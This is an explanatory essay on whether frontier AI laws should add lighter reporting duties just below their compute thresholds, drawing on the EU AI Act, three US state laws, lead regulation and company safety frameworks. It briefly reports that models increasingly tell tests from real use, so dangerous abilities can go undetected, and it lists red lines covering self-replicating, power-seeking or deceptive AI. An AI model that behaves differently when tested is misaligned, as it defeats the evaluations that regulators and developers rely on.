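# Reporting bands below regulatory thresholds for frontier AI

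## What a reporting band is and which AI thresholds it would sit under

A reporting band is a range just below a regulatory threshold in which a company owes lighter duties, mainly to notify a regulator and supply information. Some export, financial and environmental rules contain such ranges. Whether laws on frontier AI should have them is a newer question, and few people have written about it under that name. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models currently available, which only a few companies can afford to build. The laws on these models set the threshold at a fixed value of some measure, and full duties begin there. A large developer past the threshold must publish its safety practices and report serious incidents, among other things, while a developer just below it may owe nothing. Legislators can leave that gap, place some duties on developers who come close to the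 threshold, or require every large developer to report wherever its models stand.

### Why the laws count training compute

Most of the thresholds are set in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares this total to the distance a car travels; the chips' operations per second would be the car's speed. People write these large totals as powers of ten, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP used a tenth of the compute of one trained with 10^26.

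Legislators count training operations because models trained with more of them tend to be more capable. According to scaling laws, a model's errors on unfamiliar data fall along a smooth curve as training compute, training data and the number of adjustable values in the model grow together. Success at practical tasks also rises, but unevenly. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Critics attribute such jumps to scoring that gives no credit for nearly correct answers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* replies that such scoring is often appropriate, since what matters about a self-driving car, for example, is how often it crashes. On either view, a regulator can infer from compute roughly how capable a model will be, but not much about which dangerous skills it will have.

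Compute is also practical to administer because a developer can estimate it before training begins and an outsider can check it afterwards. A training run near the frontier costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies with no need for a written exemption.

Compute thresholds also have clear weaknesses. The article cites estimates that better algorithms are equivalent to doubling the training budget every nine months, so the models above a fixed threshold become more capable over time, and some models below it have abilities that once required far more compute. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data, can also add considerable ability with very little compute. The article therefore recommends using compute as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with some mechanism for updating the threshold.

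The alternative is a capability threshold, which is based on what a model can do, such as give material help with a biological weapon. This is closer to the harm that legislators have in mind, but finding out whether a model has crossed the threshold requires testing, and the result depends on how well the testing is done. Present laws mostly use compute to decide which developers they cover, then require those developers to assess their models' capabilities. Some companies' own policies also set alert thresholds, which are test scores below a capability threshold that prompt a closer look.

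### The lines in force

The first compute threshold to take effect was a US reporting rule. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report models above 10^26 FLOP to the federal government, including models still in development. President Trump revoked the order on taking office. Congress has not replaced it, though bills are pending, but state law still uses the 10^26 threshold.

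The European Union's AI Act uses two compute thresholds. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the lower one at 10^23 FLOP. Above it, the Commission will normally treat a model as "general-purpose" if the model can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and allows exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech does not count as general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, but an unusually versatile model below 10^23 does. Companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, which the Act calls providers, must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

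The heavier duties begin at 10^25 FLOP, where the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". Providers must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. According to the law firm Steptoe, a provider above the threshold may argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

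Under the EU AI Act's *Recital 112*, providers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the recital, a company can know this before training ends because large training runs take planning and the chips have to be set aside beforehand. Early notice lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, prepare for a release and start talking to the provider. The recital gives special weight to models that a developer plans to release openly, because regulators have less power to correct problems once copies are in circulation.

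The 10^25 threshold may change. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, favoured a revision. The Commission can change it by delegated act, without reopening the law. An internal note listed the review among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, however, the Commission had still not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes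 the threshold as under review, but the Commission does not appear to have made a decision, so the threshold remains 10^25.

Three American states have since passed laws that combine a compute threshold with a revenue threshold: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. California's law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer as one that also had revenue above 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a model, covering items such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, and must report critical safety incidents to a state office. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a framework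 for managing catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. In addition, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

New York's original law defined large developers as those that had spent more than $5 million on compute for one model and more than $100 million on compute in total. The legislature replaced that test with California's revenue threshold, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement listing their owners and contact persons, and to renew it every two years. Illinois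 followed with its own law in July 2026 and became the first state to require a yearly independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Law | Compute line | Revenue line | Deadline for incident reports | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, indicative | None | No such duty | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP, presumption | None | Without undue delay | Enforceable since August 2026 |
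| California SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million | 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | $500 million | 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | $500 million | 72 hours | Disclosure statements from 2027, frameworks and audits from 2028 |

The three state laws all count the operations used in the original training run plus those used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. The EU also counts cumulatively, and includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Published estimates of a model's compute often cover only the final run of pre-training, the first and largest stage, so even an accurate estimate can be lower than the legal figure.

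Only a handful of models currently exceed the American threshold, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those projections are right, many developers will spend part of the next few years just below the threshold.

### Five choices that make a band

To place a reporting band under one of these thresholds, a legislator has to settle five matters, the first of which is what the band should measure. The natural choice is whatever the threshold measures. If the band were set by compute and the threshold by capabilities, developers would file reports without anyone knowing how close they were to the threshold.

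The next choice is the band's floor, where the lighter duties begin. A high floor covers only developers about to cross the threshold. Lowering the floor brings in more developers and warns the regulator earlier, but also creates more paperwork about models that will never come near the threshold.

A developer in the reporting band might have to submit only a one-page notice that a training run has begun, with its planned size and a contact person, or it might have to submit a summary of safety tests at the end. These duties have to stay well short of those that apply above the regulatory threshold, because if the two sets matched, the bottom of the band would in effect become the regulatory threshold.

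A reporting band also needs a rule for who sees the reports, and the state laws offer precedents for both public and confidential reporting. Developers publish transparency reports on their websites. They send summaries of risk from internal use to a state office in confidence, and the statutes exempt these summaries from public-records requests. A developer with an unreleased model will care more about who sees the reports than about the length of the form, because a notice that it is training a large model is commercially sensitive.

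The remaining choice is whether work done in the band counts towards the full duties. Suppose a developer tests a model just below the line and then trains it further, across the line. If the regulator accepts the earlier tests as part of the full assessment, the developer has only done some of the required work early. If the developer must start again, it has to repeat that work, and the band becomes a small penalty for having come close to the line.

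Suppose the regulatory threshold is 10^26 FLOP, as in the three states, and the reporting band starts at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a hypothetical floor that no statute contains. Developer A plans a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which falls within the band, and Developer B plans one of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which falls below it. Without the band, neither developer would have any duties to the state for these runs. The band would require A to send the notice and meet any other lighter duties, but B would still have none.

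If A spends a further 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning after the main run, its total will reach 1.05 × 10^26, which is over the American threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that the compute used to train notable models rose four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. A developer that kept to that pace would pass through the whole band in nine or ten months. In the EU, where the heavier duties start at 10^25 FLOP, both developers would already be well over the threshold.

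### What current law has instead

Existing laws contain several devices that resemble a band and that people could easily mistake for one.

The simplest alternative to a band is a lower threshold. The EU imposes its heavier duties at a tenth of the compute that the American states require, and any of those states could lower its threshold too. If a state lowered it to 3 × 10^25, developer A would owe the full set of duties, whereas under a band it would owe a notice. There would still be an abrupt edge at the new threshold, with developer B just beneath it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used the same figure for fine-tuning. It would have treated an already covered model as a new covered model if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25, but it created no lighter duties for anyone training from scratch below 10^26.

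A wide lower tier resembles a reporting band more closely, but its duties serve different purposes. Under the EU AI Act, general-purpose models between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP carry lighter duties than the models above them. This tier spans a factor of one hundred, and a provider at the bottom has the same duties as one at 9 × 10^24, just below the upper threshold. The documentation helps companies that build products on a model, and the training summary helps copyright holders find out whether a provider has used their work. Both would make sense even if the Act had no upper threshold. The duties in a band exist because of the threshold above it. They show a regulator who is about to cross that threshold and whether those who seem to be below it really are.

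The European tier still gives regulators some of the information a reporting band would. The European Commission notes that providers must give the AI Office their technical documentation on request, so the office can look into a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP if it already has a reason to. But the office has to know which provider to ask, and the Act exempts many openly released models from this duty unless they fall into the systemic-risk category.

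Advance notice differs from a reporting band because it applies only to models that will cross the threshold. An EU provider must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass 10^25, so Steptoe advises providers to estimate total compute before any large training run. A provider that plans to stop at 9 × 10^24 does not have to notify. Under an American version of the rule, with the threshold at 10^26, developer A would not have to notify unless its plans changed. Advance notice gives the regulator time to prepare for models that will be covered, but no information about those that stop just short.

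California and New York have a weaker version of the same mechanism. Their definitions of a frontier developer include anyone who has started to train a model and "intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold, so a developer qualifies before its training compute reaches 10^26 operations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* omits "intends to use" and refers to a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model, which courts may or may not interpret the same way. None of the three laws requires a special notice when a training run begins.

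Regulators are exploring advance notice for capabilities too. Providers can choose to follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that, at a meeting of the Code's signatories, the Commission discussed requiring providers to forecast when future systems may exceed the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. Such a forecast would alert the AI Office before anyone reached a threshold, but the duty would still fall on companies already inside the heavier regime.

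The last of these devices is the lighter set of duties for smaller firms. In all three states, a frontier developer with revenue of 500 million dollars or less must publish the short transparency report and report incidents, but it needs no framework. In New York and Illinois, the main civil penalties, up to a million dollars for a first violation, apply only to large developers, so smaller ones face little penalty for neglecting their duties. The lighter duties depend on company size, but they apply only once a model is over the compute threshold. A start-up with modest sales and a model at 2 × 10^26 must report an incident within days, while Developer A need not report one involving its model at 9 × 10^25, even if A is one of the richest companies in the world. This would still be so if A had trained a larger model the year before. That model would make A a frontier developer, but the duties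 to publish and report concern its frontier models, and the new model is not one.

None of these laws contains a true reporting band, and neither did the revoked executive order. The closest provision is in the Californian and Illinois statutes but not New York's. Under it, frontier developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report critical safety incidents involving models below the threshold. The provision sets no lower limit on the size of those models, but it applies only to frontier developers, which are those that have trained a model above 10^26 or started to train one. The runs described here would not qualify A or B as frontier developers.

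California's legislators acknowledged the gap in SB 53's findings, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be needed. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can determine before training that the law will cover them, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) counts the choice of which companies to cover among the design decisions that will shape how California manages these risks for years.

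A review of definitions could lead to a lower threshold or a different revenue test, but it would not by itself create lighter duties below the threshold. New York's regulator can add reporting requirements by rule, but the statute applies only to frontier models, and a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not one. In the EU, the Commission can move the 10^25 threshold without new legislation, but this would change where the heavier duties begin, not what they require. A reporting band would probably need an amendment to the law in each of these places.

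## The case for one hard line and nothing below it

Nobody seems to have published a full argument against reporting bands. The writers who come closest were defending compute thresholds against critics who wanted none, and their reasons apply to bands only with some further argument. Their combined case is that a single threshold tells developers in advance what will be required of them and costs little to administer. It also exempts smaller developers, so a small regulator can concentrate on the few models most likely to be dangerous. On this view, a band would weaken these advantages and give the regulator too little in return.

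### Knowing the duties in advance

Legal theorists distinguish between rules, which fix the content of a duty before anyone acts, and standards, which leave a court or regulator to fix it afterwards. A law that requires a safety framework for any model above 10^26 FLOP is a rule, while one that requires "reasonable care" from anyone developing a dangerous model is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argued that rules usually cost more to write, but standards cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the courts that later judge their conduct. He added that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can cheaply work out what a rule requires.

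Frontier AI seems to suit a rule because a developer knows its planned compute before training but may discover a dangerous ability only after paying for the training run. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments, too, often learn what a system can do only after training or even release, by which time someone may have stolen or misused it.

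Gavin Newsom, the governor who vetoed California's SB 1047, questioned this approach, asking whether the state should instead evaluate "the system's actual risks", whatever the model cost to train. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied that this would mean expensive tests on every new model, including thousands that foreseeably pose no risk. Many start-ups could not pay for these tests, though large companies could.

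These arguments favour a numerical threshold over a vague standard, but they do not favour one number over two. A band that starts at 3 × 10^25 FLOP is also a rule, and a developer can check in advance whether it applies. Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from the law's level of detail, which he describes in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) as how finely the law distinguishes between kinds of behaviour. Finer distinctions can match duties to risks more closely, but someone has to draft them and everyone affected has to learn them. If only a handful of companies will ever fall within a band, drafting it may not be worth the trouble, although a regulator can easily explain it to so few.

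### Sparing most developers

Transformer describes a two-stage system. Every model above the threshold is tested for dangerous capabilities, and the government restricts a model only if the results justify it. Since the threshold decides only which models to test, it can be fairly crude. It would also rise slowly, so that only the largest developers ever had to comply. Belfield thinks regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies worldwide, each doing one or two frontier training runs a year. Even an office with few staff could follow each run.

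Lower thresholds cover far more models. In 2017 only two models had used more than 10^23 FLOP, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts over 200 since then. The article warns that a low threshold burdens both regulators and developers, and says it is unwarranted as long as smaller general-purpose models have not posed extreme risks. But it accepts that governments could use several thresholds with different duties at each.

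Transformer also observed that frontier models tended to arrive in waves. OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Google's Gemini 1.0 and Meta's Llama 3.1 had similar abilities and training compute. If models cluster, a legislator can put the threshold in the gap between two generations, and a band just below it would be almost empty. This argument was more plausible when the article appeared, before GPT-5, than it is now. If the number of large models grows as projected, some developers will probably be just below the threshold wherever it is set.

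Belfield says a key advantage of a compute threshold is that training runs below it "would not face the same regulatory burden" as those above. A reporting band is compatible with this, because a one-page notice is much less burdensome than the full set of duties. Those who want no duties below the threshold need to show that even light ones cause trouble.

### A second threshold under another name

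One such problem is that a band adds a second threshold. Suppose again that the floor is 3 × 10^25 FLOP and that Developer B plans a run of 2.5 × 10^25. If B then uses another model to generate training data, or fine-tunes for longer than it planned, someone has to decide which of those operations count and whether the total has passed the floor. The regulator already has to settle such questions at 10^26. With a band, it would also have to settle them at the floor, where developers would probably be more numerous and have fewer lawyers.

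How much this matters depends on what developers must do once they cross the floor. Developers might hire lawyers or redesign a training run to avoid writing a long safety report, but few would do so to avoid sending a one-page notice. The objection is therefore weak against a band with very light duties, unless those duties are likely to grow.

Belfield shows how they might grow, although he recommends this growth. He begins with a duty to notify the government before a frontier training run. As systems become more capable, regulators could also require a risk assessment, perhaps a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that nuclear operators submit. Eventually they could require approval before the run begins. Reports on large data centres could likewise lead to audits and inspections. Belfield expects the institutions already in place to generate "internal incentives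 and pressures for closing loopholes". A developer who read this might well doubt that a duty at 3 × 10^25 would stay limited to notification.

But the duties Belfield describes apply to frontier runs, so they could grow in the same way under a single threshold. He also ties each step to rising risk, and if the risk rises, heavier duties may be justified. Light duties also don't always grow. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules under Executive Order 14110, covering planned training, the results of adversarial testing and safety measures. President Trump revoked the order a few months later, which left the proposal's future uncertain.

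### The EPA's lead trigger level

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) created an intermediate level for lead in drinking water and removed it three years later. Most lead in tap water comes from corroding pipes and plumbing, so utilities take samples at customers' taps. They compare the 90th percentile, the value that only a tenth of the samples exceed, with an "action level". The EPA set the action level at 15 parts per billion in 1991.

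The action level works much like a compute threshold. The EPA uses it to decide which utilities must carry out detailed work on corrosion. It is not a safe limit, since the EPA knows of no safe level of lead. About 93% of the roughly 67,000 water systems under the rule serve 10,000 people or fewer, and many lack the expertise for such work. In 1991 the EPA reasoned that sparing small and medium systems with low readings would make the rule "administratively workable".

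The EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations Lead and Copper Rule Revisions* (2021) added a "trigger level" of 10 parts per billion of lead to make utilities act before they reached the action level of 15. Utilities between the two levels had to sample every year, and those above 15 had to sample every six months. Larger utilities with lead pipes had to agree on replacement goals with their state if they were between the two levels, and replace 3% of the pipes a year if they were above 15. Utilities that already treated their water against corrosion had to start readjusting the treatment at either level. The duties at the trigger level went well beyond reporting, and some overlapped with those at the action level.

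The EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations for Lead and Copper* (2024) removed the trigger level and lowered the action level to 10 µg/L. The agency gave three reasons for removing the intermediate tier: the rule was complex, it was difficult to implement, and two lead levels were hard to explain to the public. Under the 2021 rule, a utility with a reading of 12 µg/L would have had to tell its customers that the lead level was high enough to require action but below the "action level".

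This supports the case for a single threshold, but the EPA was acting on a prediction. Under the 2024 rule, utilities must follow most of the pre-2021 requirements until the new ones apply in November 2027, so it seems no utility ever had to act on the trigger level. The EPA also required utilities to replace nearly all the lead pipes they control within ten years, regardless of their lead readings, which reduced the need for an intermediate level.

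The EPA also kept the lower threshold, 10. A utility with a reading of 12 owed intermediate duties under the 2021 rule and will owe the full set under the 2024 rule. The agency estimated that 73% of systems with both lead pipes and corrosion treatment were at or below 15 and 60% were at or below 10, based on their highest readings from 2012 to 2020, adjusted for its new sampling method. About one in eight of these systems therefore fell between the two levels, where the EPA replaced lighter duties with full ones.

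The agency chose 10 mainly because data from 6,551 systems showed that it was representative of what good treatment achieves. It also had a legal reason, because US drinking-water law does not allow a revision to weaken existing protection. Without the intermediate trigger level, an action level above 10 would have let some treatment duties start at higher lead levels than under the 2021 rule. The trigger level had therefore made it harder to set the action level above 10.

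The EPA's decision is better evidence that light duties grow into full ones than anything in Belfield's proposals, because the threshold for lighter duties in 2021 became the threshold for full duties in 2024. A band in AI law would have the same effect only if the law had a similar ban on weakening the rules, and the European Commission, for one, can move its compute threshold up or down. An American state that followed the EPA's example would abolish the band and lower the main threshold to 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Developer A, with its run of 9 × 10^25, would then owe the full duties. The EPA's decision is therefore a poor precedent for keeping the threshold at 10^26 and requiring nothing below it.

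The 2024 rule is still in effect, but the American Water Works Association, which represents utilities, has challenged it in court. The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *EPA Is Right To Defend the Lead and Copper Rule Improvements* lists the ten-year deadline for replacing pipes as one of the association's two main targets. The EPA defended the rule in February 2026, and a federal appeals court heard the case on 30 September, according to Kutzing and McProud of the engineering firm CDM Smith. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

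### OpenAI's lower risk levels

OpenAI made a similar change to its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide what safeguards its models need. The first version had four risk levels: low, medium, high and critical. In April 2025 the company dropped the low and medium levels, Axios reported in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Under the new version, a model at the high level needs safeguards before release, and one at the critical level also needs them during development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said the revision as a whole brought "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

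The lower levels had made little practical difference. In the first version, OpenAI allowed itself to release a model only if it scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and to continue developing one only if it scored high or below, so low and medium scores had the same effect on both decisions. This is a good reason to drop the distinction between them, but not a reason to reject a reporting band, because developers in the band would have an obligation that those below it would not.

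OpenAI's staff can also still see test results for which the policy has no named level, but an outside regulator can see them only if the company publishes or reports them. The old levels gave outsiders some idea of how close a model was to the high level. For instance, OpenAI's recent models had reached medium on persuasion. In the same revision that removed the levels, the company also stopped evaluating persuasion specifically. That was a separate decision, but both left the public with less information about models below the high level.

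### What happens below the line

A state with a threshold at 10^26 and no band would have no official information about Developer A's run of 9 × 10^25. Transformer doubts that companies could hide large training runs, since few would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. But A would not need to lie, because no one would have asked. The state might know from the news that A had released a new model, but not how much compute it took or how it performed in safety tests.

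This gap also makes it harder to keep the threshold in the right place. Transformer suggests raising it if the models above it turn out to be harmless. Tests on those models would provide evidence for raising it, but would not show whether better algorithms had made models below the threshold dangerous. A regulator needs information about those smaller models to know when to lower it. Transformer acknowledges the question of whether thresholds should eventually rise or fall, but leaves it aside.

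It does suggest ways to catch dangerous models that use less training compute. A law could count other kinds of compute, such as the compute a model uses to answer questions, or cover any model with abilities similar to those of models above the threshold. Transformer calls this "a bit of a fudge", especially the test of similar abilities. The Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 serves a similar purpose.

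Provisions like these are closer to standards than to rules, because a developer below the threshold cannot be sure in advance whether its model will count as similar or whether the Commission will designate it. By Kaplow's reasoning, a single threshold gives developers the most certainty only if legislators exempt every model below it. If they want to be able to regulate some of those models, a band with a fixed floor may be more predictable than a single threshold with discretionary exceptions.

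## The case for a reporting band below the line

Nobody seems to have argued for a reporting band in frontier AI law under that name, so the case for one has to draw on writing about safety margins and early warning. It has four premises. First, the measures regulators use are too noisy to trust at a single cutoff. Second, regulators need time to prepare before a developer crosses the line. Third, a smaller jump in obligations at the line gives developers less reason to stay under it. Fourth, information about models just below the line helps regulators judge whether it is in the right place. A legislator can accept some of these premises without the others, and each leads to a somewhat different band.

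### Why a single point may not be enough

Compute is easier to measure than most things a regulator might care about, but there is no standard method for counting it. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the compute of the main training run, and it added about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. An extra 14% would take Developer A from 9 × 10^25 FLOP to just over 10^26. The share may well have grown since, because developers increasingly improve their models after the initial training, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second International AI Safety Report. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, but the state laws count later training too, so a model can be over the legal line even if their method puts it under.

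Training compute is only loosely linked to danger. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise a model's performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Capability tests measure dangerous abilities more directly, but they also make errors. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed before release.

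The floor of a band is just as noisy as the line above it, but a mistake at the floor does little harm. A developer sends a notice it did not owe, or the state misses one, whereas a mistake at the line decides whether a large developer owes a full safety framework for the first time.

Legislators could also allow for noise by lowering the threshold. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators might add a safety buffer of about a factor of ten, to allow for future improvements in what developers do after the main training run. A reporting band could cover the same buffer with much lighter duties than a lower threshold would impose. The width it needs depends on the size of measurement errors and how quickly algorithms improve.

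One argument for a reporting band is based on the time it takes to prepare for a dangerous model. The *Issue Brief* on thresholds from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, favours setting thresholds in advance, partly because biological and cyber risks can take a lot of money and time to address before release. A regulator also needs time to prepare, for example to find qualified testers and arrange secure access to the model.

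European-style advance notice would give the state little time in Developer A's case, because A decided only later to add the reinforcement learning that took its model over the line. With a band, the state would have known for months that the model existed, how large it was planned to be and whom to call. The band is useful only if a fair number of the developers in it go on to cross the line, and if regulators use the early reports they receive. Experience with early reports in other industries bears on the second condition.

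A light reporting band would only slightly reduce a developer's incentive to stay just below the line. Under a single line, a developer that trims a planned training run from 1.01 × 10^26 to 9.9 × 10^25 operations avoids every duty attached to that model. Economists call this kind of jump in burden a notch. A band makes the jump smaller because developers just below the line already have some duties, but it does so only by those duties' share of the full burden, and a one-page notice is a tiny share. To halve the jump, legislators would have to move half of the burden into the band, which would then no longer be light.

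Heim and Koessler also doubt that developers can easily dodge a compute threshold, because a model trained with less compute will generally be less capable. The best available evidence on this point is how firms behave just below thresholds in tax, finance and environmental law.

Heim and Koessler thought the US government should consider at least every couple of months whether its threshold needed changing.

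A regulator deciding whether to lower the threshold needs to know what models below it can do. A compute figure alone would not help much, so developers would have to submit test results good enough for the regulator to learn from. The evidence to look for is whether near-threshold reports in other fields have ever led a regulator to move a threshold.

The premises therefore call for different reporting duties. Early warning requires only a short notice before training. Evidence about the line requires test results, which come after training. Reducing the motive to stay under the line requires duties heavy enough to be worth avoiding, and critics of bands fear those duties most.

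### Lead in workplace air

The clearest precedent for a band is the American rule on lead in workplace air. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limits lead to 50 micrograms per cubic metre, averaged over an eight-hour day, and sets an "action level" of 30. An employer with readings between the two is within the limit but must measure again at least every six months. It must also train the workers concerned and provide medical checks, including blood tests, for anyone exposed at that level for more than 30 days a year. Above 50, the employer must measure every three months, reduce the exposure, for instance with better ventilation, and supply respirators in the meantime.

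The action level is lower because air samples cover only a few days and exposure varies from day to day. A worker with a reading of 40 on the test day may well breathe more than 50 on another day. The action level makes the employer test the air more often where a breach is most likely, and the blood tests show whether workers are absorbing lead despite acceptable air readings.

This is close to what a reporting band in AI law would do. Both figures use the same measure, and the duties between them are mostly to gather information, while the duties above 50 are to reduce exposure. The EPA's trigger level for lead in drinking water mixed the two kinds of duty, and the agency removed it after three years, whereas OSHA's action level has lasted since the late 1970s. The two cases differ in too many ways to prove much, but they suggest that an intermediate tier is more workable when it only requires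 people to measure and monitor.

The action level is a good precedent for lighter duties below a line but a poorer one for reporting to a regulator, because employers keep their exposure records and tell workers the results but do not routinely send them to OSHA, which can ask to see them. Employers also have to assess workers' exposure to know whether it has reached the action level. The equivalent step is not very difficult for a band set by compute, since developers estimate their compute anyway, but a band set by capabilities would require testing models that might turn out to be far below the floor. Unlike the lead in a workshop, training compute has also grown four- or fivefold a year.

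British nuclear regulation also uses two risk thresholds. Regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). Between the two, operators have to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. That duty goes well beyond reporting, and it depends on estimates of the risk. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable for this and recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now.

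### Margins and warnings in AI governance

Heim and Koessler come closest to stating a principle that would support a band. They argue that regulators should attach lighter and less final duties to crude measures of risk, and heavier duties to better measures. They also argue that, other things being equal, stricter requirements should have a higher threshold. Lighter requirements could therefore start at a lower one, though Heim and Koessler do not draw this conclusion or propose a band.

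Heim and Koessler discuss where to put a single compute threshold. In 2024 they divided models into three groups: above the frontier (10^26 to 10^27 operations), at the frontier (10^25 to 10^26), and below it (10^24 to 10^25). Covering models below the frontier would create a large "margin of safety", in their words, but would also burden companies whose models later turned out to be harmless. They also mention a threshold that moves automatically to stay a factor of ten below the largest model so far. A legislator could let the floor of a band move this way and leave the line fixed, but developers would then find it harder to know their duties in advance.

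Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory have proposed something that sounds more like a band. *Towards AI-45° Law* starts from the idea that safety should improve at the same rate as capability, which gives a 45-degree line when one is plotted against the other. The paper adopts "red lines" from an international group of scientists, covering AI systems that copy or improve themselves, seek power, help to build weapons, carry out cyberattacks or deceive people. Beneath these it places a "yellow line", an early warning that a system's abilities are approaching a dangerous level.

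A model below the yellow line would need only basic tests, while one above it would need stricter assurance and safety measures. The red lines mark outcomes that nobody should allow. The yellow line corresponds to the regulatory threshold in present law, and the duties between yellow and red would be at least as strict as those California applies above 10^26 operations. Yang and colleagues do not say how far apart the lines should be, and think that scientists first need to agree on where they lie.

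Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in 2025, must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin allows for errors in their tests, later gains in a model's abilities and safeguards that work less well than expected. Between full assessments, the companies must also run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points they choose, which can be dates, stages of development or amounts of training compute. A reporting band's duties would also be lighter than a full assessment, but the Code's two requirements apply only to models that the Act already treats as posing systemic risk, so a provider that plans to stop at 9 × 10^24 FLOP does not have to meet either one.

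In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to testing a model for dangerous abilities every time the model's effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold, and at least every three months. A 2024 revision kept the fourfold step but lengthened the interval to six months, and Anthropic has rewritten the policy since. Testing at fixed multiples makes it less likely that a model will pass a capability threshold unnoticed. But the spacing is the same whether the model is close to the threshold or far from it, so the tests do not single out models just below the threshold, as a reporting band would.

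### Google's alert thresholds

Google has the most developed company version of a band. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless Google takes precautions. One of these levels concerns help with high-impact cyberattacks. Google sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than the critical levels, because a model might otherwise reach one before the next round of tests. An alert can rest on expert judgement as well as test scores. When a model triggers an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards. If the model is well short of the critical level and the risk is acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold instead.

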